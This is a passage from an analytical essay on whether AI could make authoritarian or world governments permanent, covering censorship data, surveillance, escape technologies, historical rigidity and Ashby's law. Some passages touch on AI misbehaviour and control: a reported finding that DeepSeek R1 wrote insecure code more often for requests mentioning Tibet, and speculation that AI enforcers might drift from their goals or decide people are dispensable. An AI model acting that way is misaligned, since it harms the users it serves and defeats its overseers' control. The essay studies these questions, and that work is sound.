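Repression may also make a regime's AI less effective at controlling people. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment censor themselves, so their data contain few examples of what they really think. An AI trained on those data will be bad at recognizing dissent, and harsher repression will make it worse. This is Wintrobe's problem applied to AI. An earlier abstract by Yang, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), calls the data problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

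The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested the idea. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used. He then simulated training a censorship system. Adding more Weibo posts barely improved the system, no matter how many he added. Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-speaking users of Twitter, which Chinese censors do not control, improved it significantly, because those users wrote things that people on Weibo no longer dared to write.

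Foreign data do not solve the whole problem. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law points out that people inside China use puns, homophones and other coded language that rarely appears on Western platforms. He cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data, and adds that human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases.

A censorship system's difficulty in recognizing new kinds of dissent matters most in a crisis, when many people suddenly say things it has rarely seen. Suppose a censor catches 90% of familiar dissent but only 30% of a new kind. On an ordinary day, if one post in a thousand is dissenting, the censor misses 100 posts in every million. If a tenth of all posts turn to the new kind of dissent, it misses 70,000. In November 2022, Chinese protesters against strict covid controls held up blank sheets of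 paper, which contained no forbidden words for censors to find.

Censors can start suppressing a new theme quickly once they know about it. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Discussion on Chinese platforms rose sharply, then the authorities suppressed it. Law reports that one user of WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about immortality that never arrived.

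In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang writes that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. That is a reasonable conclusion about classifiers that learn from large numbers of labeled posts. It is less convincing for general-purpose models, because once officials noticed that blank paper had become a symbol of protest, they could tell the model so in one sentence.

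A world government would have a harder problem than China has, because no free country would be left to supply the missing data. A reader of Farrell's post recalls an old joke in which communism conquers the world but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist to know what goods should cost. A permanent regime could similarly tolerate free speech in a small enclave, though ideas might spread from it. The regime could also interview people in secret or monitor their private conversations.

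A regime may not need to know what people think. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 through a cohesive elite and close ties with the army, relying on local officials and informants for information. It did not need an accurate forecast of protest to survive the 1989 protests, and a regime with loyal AI enforcers could survive with even less information about public opinion.

### Searching for rare enemies

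Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that regimes that try to find dissidents before they act face a "calibration dilemma", a choice between accusing innocent people and missing real opponents. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would find nearly all ten but would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police pursued every alert, they would anger thousands of people, and if they raised the threshold for an alert, they would miss some of the ten.

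The two political scientists go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a million, instead of one in a hundred, would flag about one innocent person along with the ten threats. Whether anyone could build such a system depends on how much people's visible behavior reveals about their intentions. The political scientists stress that people change their behavior once they know which signals the police are watching. They also distinguish finding a known suspect in a crowd, which AI does well, from predicting which of millions of ordinary people will cause trouble.

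A regime could pay for AI investigators to check all 10,000 alerts. That would reduce wrongful arrests, but the investigators would look only at people the alerts had already flagged, so an opponent who had never said or done anything suspicious would probably still go undetected.

### Errors that confirm themselves

A ruler may also receive bad information from his own side. Farrell, Newman and Wallace warn in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI distorts decision-making and makes dictators more dangerous. Farrell argues in a 2023 post that officials whose careers depend on statistics falsify them, and a model trained on the falsified figures repeats the errors. Decisions based on the model then produce more data that seem to confirm it. Democracies have this problem too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose the mistakes.

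Suppose two districts have the same number of dissidents, but one starts with 60% of the police patrols. That district will record about 60% of the arrests. A model that allocates patrols according to arrests will keep sending 60% of patrols there, and nobody will find out that the districts have the same number of dissidents. If that district's police chief also inflates his arrest figures to show zeal, its share of patrols will grow.

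Farrell describes the 2022 article's claims as plausible but unproven. China's covid controls are a partial example, because officials abused a tool rather than being misled by a model. During the pandemic, each resident had a health code on their phone, and a red one could bar them from travel and public places. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to stop them from traveling to a protest about their frozen savings. The data then recorded a health risk that did not exist. In December 2022, after the blank-paper protests, Beijing abruptly lifted most of its covid restrictions.

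Replacing human officials with AI administrators would remove the main source of falsified figures, because the AIs would have no careers to protect. It would also remove the subordinates who sometimes risk telling a ruler that his figures are wrong. The regime's decisions would still shape the data it used to make later decisions. It could break this loop by sending some patrols to randomly chosen places and comparing their results with those of other patrols, but only if someone wanted to know the answer. A ruler who punished unwelcome findings would soon stop receiving them, unless his AI systems were built to report them anyway.

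### How well censored models perform

Censorship does not seem to have badly hurt Chinese AI models, which suggests that innovation does not need open information in every field. In 2026 the political scientist Rory Truex asked two leading researchers on Chinese censorship, Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, about its effect on the models. According to his *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, both said that Chinese models perform very well on most tasks, which have nothing to do with politics. Pan said that the models became clearly more restrictive after the government required companies to censor them. The Chinese-language text used to train models was already censored and full of propaganda.

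Both researchers had also seen censorship interfere with ordinary tasks. Pan asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, and when an answer touched on Mao Zedong, the service deleted the whole conversation, including the information about tickets and opening times. Roberts found that DeepSeek would not analyze some Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. Neither knew how common such failures are.

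In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions it had been avoiding, and reported that its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. This suggests that censorship had not been holding the model back in those fields. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that R1 ordinarily wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time, but did so 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. The researchers did not think DeepSeek had necessarily intended this, and suggested it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party's line. Perplexity competes with R1 and CrowdStrike sells protection against it, so independent confirmation would be useful.

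So far, political censorship seems to have hampered technical work only slightly and unevenly. A government can censor the history of Tiananmen Square and still let its engineers read foreign papers on chip design, which considerably weakens the second premise. But Chinese engineers can read those papers because other countries publish them. According to Yang's *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, censorship and propaganda in authoritarian countries can also shape the output of AI built in democracies. Nobody knows how well a civilization would innovate if one censor had controlled all of its text for several generations.

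### Technologies of escape

The third premise depends on whether subjects can use new technology faster than a regime can counter it. Pan told Truex that no technology favors citizens or governments from the start. Around the time of the 2011 Arab Spring uprisings, observers called social media a "liberation technology", but governments later learned to use it for repression. Roberts describes the contest between citizens and governments as a game of cat and mouse. She says AI has so far made censorship easier in one respect, because most people get their answers from a few models, so a government can block the foreign ones and control the rest.

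End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it, which stops a state from reading everyone's messages as they cross the network. Governments have responded by blocking the apps that offer it, promoting domestic apps that they can inspect, and searching people's phones. Encryption does not protect messages on a phone that the police have unlocked. In 2018 Russia ordered a block on Telegram, a messaging app that had refused to hand over its encryption keys. The attempt disrupted many unrelated services while Telegram kept working for most users, and Russia dropped the ban in 2020.

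Satellite internet bypasses the cables and exchanges that a state controls. After protests broke out in Iran in 2022, the American company SpaceX made its Starlink service available there, and smugglers brought in the terminals. In 2025 Iran's parliament made it a crime to use them. During the mass protests of January 2026, the authorities shut down almost the entire internet. Some people used Starlink to send news and videos abroad, though users reported heavy jamming.

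Iran had also installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the cameras had not ended this disobedience and could not keep millions of people off the streets in all 31 provinces in January. The regime survived by firing live ammunition and bringing in foreign militias, killing perhaps more than 30,000 people. The outcome depended on armed men who were willing to shoot, not on the cameras or the satellites. With AI enforcers, a future regime would avoid the risk that such men would refuse.

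Open-weight models could become a third way around censorship. People can run these models on their own hardware, so the developer cannot withdraw them or see how people use them. A user could consult one about law, medicine or history without leaving a record on a company's servers. Governments can require developers to censor the models before release, as China does, but other people can then undo some of the censorship, as Perplexity did. Governments can also restrict the powerful chips that the largest models need.

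Most of these tools depend on people beyond the regime's reach. Starlink works in Iran because Iran cannot order SpaceX to switch it off, and an uncensored model has to come from someone free to train it. Encryption depends on them least, since it needs only mathematics and a device its owner controls. But a world government that ran every chip factory could build inspection into every new device and wait for the old ones to wear out. The history of escape technologies therefore supports the skeptic's case much more for regimes with neighbors than for a dominant institution. Even such an institution would have to anticipate every new tool its own scientists or subjects invented, unless it prevented them from inventing any.

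### Japan without guns

Tokugawa Japan is the best-known case of a state that gave up an important technology. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa family took control in 1603 after more than a century of civil war. Their government, the shogunate, restricted gunmaking to a few places, licensed the makers, and ordered so few guns that many gunsmiths went out of business. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639, and from 1641 it confined European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki.

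In July 1853 an American naval squadron under Matthew Perry arrived near the capital to demand trade, and the government began to rearm. Domains that had long resented Tokugawa rule armed too, some with thousands of imported rifles, and in 1868 they overthrew the shogunate.

*AGI and Lock-in* cites Japan's suppression of guns, a case taken from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. It argues that Japan could suppress them as long as no better-armed power arrived, so a world government, with no outside rivals, could do so indefinitely. The two centuries between the expulsion of the Portuguese and Perry's arrival are a long time for a technology ban to last.

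Historians have since qualified this account. Japanese villagers kept many guns for hunting and protecting crops from animals, and in some regions they may have had more than the samurai. The shogunate tightly controlled guns as weapons of war, and peace had removed most of the demand for them. It did not ban technical progress in general. Japanese farming, printing and medicine all developed under its rule, and scholars studied European science from Dutch books. The case therefore supports the claim that a secure state can neglect one weapon for a long time, but it is not evidence that a state can halt all progress.

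The Tokugawa shogunate lasted 265 years, a little less than the average empire in Ciliberti's data. Controlling guns and foreign contact may have helped it last that long, but its lifespan was not unusual.

### Stopping progress everywhere

A dominant institution might do better because it would face no foreign threat like Perry's fleet. The first premise of the dilemma, that falling behind one's neighbors risks conquest, would be much weaker for a world government. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, foreign threats push a ruler who fears losing power to modernize. Without them, he could block innovation and lose only the extra wealth.

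Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a halt to technological progress could be selective. They think ordinary progress is not very likely to corrupt an AI system's goals, so the institution might need to ban little besides weapons of mass destruction and AI more capable than its own. Enforcers could not reliably monitor more capable AI because they would not understand its plans. The ban would make testing easier, because testers would always be at least as capable as the systems they tested. They also expect a society with advanced AI to be very rich, and giving up further growth for stability is a smaller sacrifice if everyone already lives well.

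A halt to technological progress would be hard to time. A regime that stopped today would lack the AI enforcers that permanence requires, so it would first have to get through the period in which AI develops fastest and rivals have the best chance of overtaking it. If it stopped too late, dangerous inventions might already exist. Finnveden and colleagues mention that an early halt could keep a civilization from leaving Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable, but by their figures Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years. A regime that hoped to last a million years would face the most difficulty in its first few decades.

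A regime that banned superior AI would need inspectors, human or artificial, who knew roughly how to build it, because they could not otherwise recognize forbidden research. These inspectors would be among the most dangerous people or systems in the society, but the regime could not enforce the ban without them. It could divide the knowledge so that no single inspector had enough to build a superior AI, but it would then have to prevent the inspectors from combining what they knew.

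A ban on research would also deprive the rulers of any benefits of that research, most obviously in medicine. A ruler who still aged could order an exception for longevity research, but that research would use general tools, such as better AI and better biology, that are hard to confine to one purpose. Xi and Putin's conversation about longevity in Beijing suggests that some rulers would be tempted to make such an exception.

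## Whether a regime can be both fixed and adaptable

A regime that halted technological progress would still have to cope with droughts, epidemics, worn-out machinery and subjects who learn from its mistakes. Skeptics argue that it could not cope without changing, and that a regime that changed enough to survive would no longer be the one its founders wanted to preserve. Defenders of the permanence thesis can answer that a regime can keep its goals while changing its methods.

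### The rigidity trap

Much of the theory comes from ecology. In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling contrasted stability with resilience. A stable system stays the same, while a resilient one can absorb a disturbance and change somewhat without losing its general functions and structure. Efforts to keep a system stable can make it less resilient. For example, putting out every small fire keeps a forest looking the same for decades, but lets dead wood build up until a fire starts that firefighters can't put out.

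Carpenter and Brock (2008), in *Adaptive Capacity and Traps*, define adaptive capacity as the ability of a living system, including a human society and its environment, to adjust its responses when internal demands or outside conditions change. A system can lose this ability in a rigidity trap, where strong, self-reinforcing controls prevent flexibility, or in a poverty trap, where connections are too loose for anyone to gather the ideas and resources needed to solve a problem. In their mathematical model, too much control reduces adaptive capacity and raises the risk of catastrophic breakdown, while too little leaves the system without the focus it needs to adapt.

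*Social Transformation and Its Human Costs in the Prehispanic U.S. Southwest* (Hegmon, Peeples and colleagues, 2008) quotes a 2002 description of the rigidity trap by Holling and others. A trapped system can persist after it has stopped being creative, because it has efficient methods of social control under which "any novelty is either smothered or sees its inventor ejected". Holling's longtime collaborator Lance Gunderson and others later stressed explicit rules about who belongs to a network and how its members deal with one another. A government that wanted to be permanent would probably adopt most of these controls and rules deliberately.

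### Ashby's law

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he gave a general reason why a controller with few options must fail. He imagined a game in which one player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome of each combination. He assumed that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes.

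Suppose a regime faces nine kinds of crisis and has three responses, and each response can produce a given outcome in only one kind of crisis. Any outcome can then occur in at most three crises, so there must be at least three different outcomes. If the regime can tolerate only one of them, it will fail in at least six crises. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "only variety can destroy variety".

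Ashby applied his law of requisite variety to dictators. People commonly said that Hitler had total control over Germany, but Ashby reckoned it at "just 1 man-power", because a controller can't regulate more than it can take in and respond to. He left this claim to be tested in the future. However, he counted only Hitler, not the officials and policemen who worked for him. If AI enforcers carry out the founders' goals, the capacity of all the enforcers counts. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) describes a stricter version of the law, which requires a controller to be at least as complex as whatever it controls. Past governments fell far short of that standard, but an institution whose AI systems far outnumbered its subjects might meet it.

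The law is also weaker than it sounds. Ashby pointed out that it does not rest on experiment, since it is a theorem about how one can fill in a table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a "limited tautology" and warns that treating it as a general truth may lead designers to overlook good controllers. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) notes that much depends on how one counts disturbances. Two crises count as different only if the same response to both would have different results. One therefore cannot show that a regime has too few responses by listing the crises it might face and counting its responses.

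Buffers also help. A tortoise's shell protects it from both bites and blows, and a granary with ten years' supply protects against famine whether the cause is drought, floods or locusts. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. An AI regime could keep large reserves and many spare copies of its systems. It could also reduce the number of disturbances, for example by halting technological progress.

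Other refinements make the law harder to satisfy. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) holds that a controller must know which response fits which disturbance. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) argues that a controller's responses must also match the scale of the problem. A thousand officials who can each handle a flood in their own district may be no use in a worldwide famine unless they can act together.

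The most important refinement for a permanent regime comes from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do and applies Ashby's law to what it will do. A regime might be able to end a famine by letting farmers trade freely, yet never do so because its founders banned markets. Its safeguards against goal drift would also limit its responses, since resets erase experience and an enforcer forbidden to consider certain arguments can't act on them even when they are right.

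### When small shocks become fatal

Ashby's game treats a controller's abilities as constant, but a society can lose its ability to recover while it still looks healthy. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simple model of public opinion. The average attitude runs from −1, when everyone is content, to 1, when everyone wants change. Next year's average is tanh(*P* + *cA*) plus random shocks, where *A* is this year's average, *P* is the seriousness of the society's problems, and *c* is the pressure to agree with one's neighbors. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1.

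The table works through the model with *c* set at 2.

| Seriousness of problems (*P*) | Where average attitude settles | Push needed to tip the society into wanting change | Share of a small disturbance left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 0.25 | −0.92 | 0.66 | 31% |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.22 | 71% |

As problems grow, people seem nearly as content as before, because each still follows the others. But the push needed to tip the society shrinks by more than three quarters, and when the problems reach a seriousness of about 0.53, contentment collapses without any push. The last column shows the warning sign, which is that a society near its tipping point takes longer to recover from each upset. As a result, each year resembles the one before it more closely and the swings grow larger.

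The team looked for this sign in timber from the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. Tree rings show the year builders felled each tree and how good that year was for growing maize. Between about 500 and 1300, building came in long bursts, and when a burst ended, people broke up their communities and changed their pottery and architecture. Before four of the five such transformations, the yearly count of felled trees showed the expected slowing down. The researchers estimated a 0.4% probability that chance alone would produce so consistent a pattern.

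Bad weather doesn't explain these endings well. Poor maize years came throughout the period, and two of the bursts ended in downturns milder than some the same societies had survived earlier. We would expect this if their resilience had worn away. But the fifth transformation, in which the whole farming population left the region in the late 1200s, had no such warning. The researchers attribute it to outside causes, including a severe change in climate.

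The results provide less evidence about rigidity. The researchers considered whether people had fallen into repeating what they did the year before, but found little support for it. Over time, the swings in building grew and building seemed to follow the climate more closely. They think crowding, inequality and violence are more likely causes, though they suspect that attachment to costly buildings and old rituals delayed overdue changes. Felled trees are also only an indirect sign of what people thought.

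A regime with AI enforcers might not fall in the way the model describes, because it could survive its subjects' discontent. It would still depend on power stations, chip factories and food supplies, which might also become slower to recover from failures. The regime could watch for that by measuring how long each recovery took, but only if it let small failures happen instead of suppressing every disturbance.

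### A test in the American Southwest

Hegmon and colleagues tested the rigidity trap by asking whether more rigid societies suffer worse when they finally change. They compared three farming societies in what is now the U.S. Southwest, none of them a state. The classic period of the Mimbres people, in New Mexico, ended around 1130. The Mesa Verde region, farther north, was almost empty by 1290. The Hohokam of the Phoenix Basin in Arizona built a huge canal system, which had gone out of use by 1450.

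The team ranked the three societies from 1 to 3 on each of 20 variables. Ten measured the severity of the change, including how many people it affected, whether they had to leave, how much of their culture disappeared, and how much disease and violence they suffered. The other ten measured rigidity in terms of integration (the extent to which people lived in large settlements and shared public buildings), hierarchy (how unequal their houses, burials and access to public buildings were), and conformity (how similar their pottery and houses were).

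| | Mimbres | Mesa Verde | Hohokam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rigidity | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average severity of the change | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Share of people in settlements of 50 or more | about 50% | about 30% | over 90% |
| What happened | Many moved to small hamlets nearby | Nearly everyone left, after warfare and drought | Population shrank over generations, mainly through deaths |

The Hohokam canals watered more than 16,000 acres and protected farmers from dry years. They also tied people to the few places on the river where the water was high enough to fill the canals. Earlier farmers had belonged to a wide regional network and could move away in bad years, but that network had broken up. People stayed despite anemia, malnutrition and shortened lives. Hegmon and colleagues suggest that hardship can make change even harder, because a starving farmer can't risk a new method that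 might fail, even if it would yield more on average.

Isolation therefore looks dangerous, and a world government would be isolated by definition. It would have no neighbors to copy, and its subjects would have nowhere to go if its farms or factories failed. The people of Mesa Verde, by contrast, survived by leaving, and their descendants are among today's Pueblo peoples.

The test is weak, however. Two unrelated rankings of three societies would match exactly one time in six, and the researchers already knew what had happened to each society when they assigned the ranks. Their measures of rigidity also give different rankings. Conformity is the measure closest to the smothering of novelty that Holling described, and judged only on conformity, the Hohokam rank as the least rigid of the three. Their overall score is high because they had large settlements and an unequal society. Mesa Verde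 is also a problem, because the tree-ring study found no sign of lost resilience before its final abandonment.

*The Historical Dynamics of Socio-ecological Traps* objects more broadly that studies of such traps treat history as background rather than as a cause. If so, calling a society trapped may only be another way of saying that it declined.

Hegmon and colleagues conclude that rigidity can delay change for some time but not forever. Evidence from three small societies can't establish that it never delays change forever. They measured how badly things ended, which doesn't show how soon a rigid society will end. The Hohokam classic period lasted 300 years, more than twice as long as the Mimbres one. A skeptic could fairly conclude from this study that a rigid world government would end horribly, but the study gives little reason to expect it to end early.

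### Hanson on rot

Robin Hanson asks in *Will World Government Rot?* why some systems improve with time while others decay. Programmers add features to a large piece of software and adapt it to new machines, usually haphazardly. Parts that were once separate come to depend on each other, so each change takes more work than the last and people make fewer of them. A cleanup can help for a while, but the owners nearly always eventually throw the program away and write a new one.

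Separating a system's parts reduces the number of pairs that might interfere with each other. A system of 100 parts contains 4,950 such pairs, but only 450 remain if its designers divide it into ten sealed groups of ten.

Hanson thinks legal systems decay in the same way, and that the Roman emperor Justinian's simplification of the law in the sixth century was a cleanup of this kind. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones. Most species adapt to a steady environment and eventually lose out to a few flexible ones. Civilizations rise and fall. By contrast, industries with many competing firms keep innovating, and life on Earth as a whole has spread into more and more environments. Hanson leaves open which group a world government would belong to. He later added a link to the finding that premodern states became more fragile over their first two centuries.

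His comparisons are suggestive, but several of them don't point toward collapse. He notes that firms' death rate does not seem to depend on their age, so old firms become sluggish without becoming more likely to fail. A regime whose only aim was to last could accept being sluggish. Software decays because people keep changing it and the machines around it, and a regime that had stopped nearly all change would avoid most of that decay. Owners discard old programs when they can get better ones, but a world government with no rival might stay in place however badly it worked. Justinian's laws outlived his empire and shaped European law for centuries, which suggests that rules can outlast the people who make them.

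AI might also make the cleanup easier. A program that could rewrite a million pages of regulations overnight could repeat Justinian's consolidation of the law as often as the regime wanted. But each rewrite could accidentally depart from the founders' intentions, so the regime would have to choose between keeping a tangle of old rules and risking error.

Hanson ends by wondering whether keeping the system very simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot. It might, but independent parts are harder to control. One of his readers guessed that a successful world government would leave almost everything to local bodies, apart from planet-wide threats and human rights. A government like that might last a very long time, but it would not be the kind skeptics are worried about.

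### Miller's two horns

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller turned the conflict between fixity and adaptation into a dilemma. In the forum post *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, he asked how any species that reproduces could live under the same oppression for thousands of generations. In the discussion below it he narrowed the argument to regimes run by AI. It goes roughly as follows:

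1. Subjects who have children vary, and whatever helps some of them to survive and reproduce under the regime will spread.
2. Sooner or later, something that spreads will weaken the regime's control.
3. If the AI's values are fixed, it can't adapt in return, and it will lose its grip.
4. If its values can change, it may keep up, but then its goals and character are no longer permanent.

Miller compares a fixed regime to a cheetah that can't adjust when gazelles find new ways to escape. If a regime can adapt, its oppression might continue, but under different values. He offers this argument as an intuition that "could easily be wrong" and says he would like to see someone work it out properly.

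Evolution is slow compared with engineering. If one person in 10,000 carried an inherited trait that gave its carriers 1% more surviving children, half the population would carry it after about 925 generations, or some 23,000 years. A million years is long enough for dozens of successive changes like this, so Miller is right that evolution can't be ignored on that scale. But the regime would have thousands of years to notice each change and could respond in months. One commenter made the same point about other mammals, which don't seem to be evolving fast enough to keep up with us.

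Another weakness of the second premise is that natural selection favors traits that lead people to have more children, whether or not those traits bring freedom. A talent for evading a limit on births would spread, but a readiness to join hopeless revolts would probably die out. Over many generations, a harsh regime might well breed a more docile population unintentionally.

A regime could also interfere directly with its subjects' biology. Commenters suggested genetic engineering for obedience, mass sterilization with children born from artificial wombs, and a cure for aging that would end the turnover of generations. Miller doubted that a regime would bother, because one that could automate all its work would have no use for docile subjects. He thinks the danger then is extinction. When another commenter suggested that farm animals already live under something like a permanent tyranny,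 Miller replied that people will stop raising them once they can grow meat without them. His point is fair about rulers who want their subjects' labor, but rulers who want to be worshipped, or who believe they are saving souls, would need living people.

The skeptic's argument is stronger if the subjects learn new ways to evade the regime and teach them to their children, because ideas spread much faster than genes. The regime could then no longer rely on evolution being slow, and would have to keep learning faster than its subjects.

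One commenter replied to Miller that multicellular organisms have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, although any cell might "rebel" by becoming cancerous, and that they may even have become better at it. This is a real example of very durable control, but it differs from a human regime in two important ways. First, a tumor nearly always dies with its host, so each cancer has to start from the beginning, while human dissidents can pass on what they have learned. Second, no single body has lasted for hundreds of millions of years. Ashby observed that the pattern of genes survives over the ages because bodies that fail leave fewer descendants. A world government would be like a single body with no offspring, so one fatal failure would end it.

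### Fixed ends and flexible means

Miller's third premise assumes that an AI with fixed values must also behave in fixed ways. Ashby had already shown why this doesn't follow. In his account of control, one part of a system sets the target and another part, the regulator, varies its actions to hit it. If the regulator is good enough, the part that sets the target has complete control over the outcome despite any disturbances. His example is a driver on a winding lane, who constantly turns the wheel to keep the same distance from the verge.

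An AI regime could be built on the same plan. Its founders would fix a goal, such as keeping their party in power, and its enforcers would be free to invent new methods. The enforcers could set rival teams of AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in the regime's defenses. The regime's own machines would then supply the variety that Ashby's law requires, and its subjects could be as uniform as the rulers liked. The rigidity trap is less of a threat to a government that can suppress novelty among its people and still produce plenty itself.

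Enforcers that are free to invent methods are harder to predict. They might reason that the party would be safer without its leaders, or without any people at all. The founders could prohibit such methods one by one, but every prohibition removes a response that the regime may one day need. Nobody knows whether any list of prohibitions could rule out the dangerous methods and still leave the enforcers adaptable enough to preserve the regime for a million years.

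The regime's goal also has to last. Precise orders go out of date, and a vague goal, such as "harmony", lasts only because enforcers can interpret it to mean almost anything. The more room a goal leaves for interpretation, the less we can predict what the regime will do from the fact that the goal has survived.

### When a changed regime is still the same regime

Miller's fourth premise depends on what counts as the same regime, and his own example of the Chinese Communist Party illustrates the difficulty. He thinks people who fear a permanent tyranny often have the party in mind and underestimate how flexible it has been. Under Mao it centralized the economy and then launched the Cultural Revolution. Deng liberalized the economy, and Xi has turned to a more assertive nationalism. The party stayed in power throughout, and Miller considers it more adaptable than most liberal democracies.

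Another commenter objected that the party's underlying logic of unlimited power had never changed, and that its adaptations had brought some of the worst famines and purges in history. Both comments still describe an organization that gave up one policy after another and kept control. If that counts as one regime, regimes can adapt without ending, and the second horn of Miller's dilemma is much weaker. If it counts as several regimes, the end of one may change very little for the people living under it.

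In Ashby's example, a mouse loses an ear while escaping from a cat, but we still say it survived. This judgment depends on which states we count as a living mouse, and Ashby admitted that we draw this line for practicality and convenience. Whether the Chinese regime counts as having survived also depends on where one draws the line.

| What has to stay the same | Has it stayed the same in China since 1949? |
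|---|---|
| The main policies | No |
| The official ideology | In name, with large changes in content |
| The organization that decides who rules | Yes |
| The public's inability to vote the rulers out | Yes |

The third row gives the feature that defines a regime, so the party has been one regime since it took over. A founder who cared about doctrine might be appalled by the second row, while most subjects would care about the fourth. The party's history therefore gives some support to the claim that a regime can last, but counts against the claim that its governing goals can.

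Gradual change makes it harder to distinguish a regime that has adapted from one that has been replaced. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of the rules it inherits, chosen at random, and replaces the rest. About two thirds of the founders' rules would be left after a thousand years and less than 2% after ten thousand, though no generation would have noticed a revolution. Finnveden and colleagues have an answer to this, since an institution that stored its founders' minds could compare each new rule with the original intention instead of with the previous rules. That would limit how far the regime drifted, but it would bring back the problem that the founders could not foresee what their successors would face.

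### A government that does not rot

Hanson has since raised a different worry in *Beware Competent World Govt*. He had long feared that a world government might rot, lead civilization to suicide or forbid people from settling other planets. These dangers didn't seem urgent to him, because existing kinds of government are so bad at running things on a large scale that a world government of that sort probably wouldn't last long.

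He had overlooked the possibility of a competent government with bad goals. He now takes it seriously because of futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy that aimed to preserve itself for as long as possible, while keeping its residents happy in the meantime, might be very good at preventing the rise of rivals. He fears that without rivals, culture could drift until humanity shrank "comfortably toward extinction".

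A futarchy keeps its goal fixed while markets change its policies as often as conditions require. No country has ever governed itself this way, so nobody knows whether a futarchy would avoid the tangle of old rules that Hanson described in his earlier essay. His change of emphasis still matters because he made the case that a world government would rot. Whether a world government decays seems to depend on how it is built, and a skeptic can't assume that it will be built badly.

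In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that weak government may be a large part of why societies have competed so much, and that this competition kept their cultures adapting. Stronger government would let a society manage with less competition. He expects this to widen the gap between societies, as those that used stronger government for harmful goals would decline faster and those that chose well would flourish. He thinks this variety would be good in the long run, after a transition that could be painful. A single world government would leave no variety to learn from, and if it chose badly, everyone would be affected.

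## The rising cost of total control

Even a competent world government would have to pay for its police, cameras, inspectors and computers for as long as it lasted. Some skeptics think the expense would eventually ruin it. They draw on the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who argued that ancient societies fell because they became too expensive to run.

### Diminishing returns to complexity

Tainter set out his theory in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Naked Capitalism's *Is a Tainter Style Collapse in Our Future* (2011) summarizes it in four propositions: societies are organizations for solving problems; they need energy to keep going; greater complexity, such as more specialized jobs, rules and layers of officials, takes more resources per person; and investment in complexity often reaches a point where each addition yields less than the one before.

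Suppose a farming society adds layers of administration one at a time, and each consumes 10 units of grain a year. The early layers build granaries and canals, while the later ones mostly supervise other layers.

| Layers | Total cost | Total benefit | Benefit of the latest layer | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 48 | 18 | 28 |
| 3 | 30 | 58 | 10 | 28 |
| 4 | 40 | 63 | 5 | 23 |
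| 5 | 50 | 64 | 1 | 14 |

Every layer does some good, so its officials can always defend it. But the fourth and fifth use up more than they bring in. People have 14 units left over with five layers, and would have 20 with one. Collapse, which for Tainter means a rapid loss of complexity, has become the more economical course. The society also has little to spare for a drought or a war.

A sensible government would stop at two or three layers, and Tainter's *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* (2011) explains why few do. Tainter thinks that societies usually grow complex to solve problems, and that problems are inevitable. This contradicts the common assumption that societies grow complex because they have surplus energy to spend, and so could choose to live more simply. A state that acquires a dangerous neighbor, for example, has to pay for a bigger army just to stay as safe as it was.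 Tainter argued in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (1996) that, over long periods, such a system needs ever larger supplies of energy or it collapses. A new source of energy, or an invention that makes work cheaper, can raise the returns on complexity for a time.

### The Roman case

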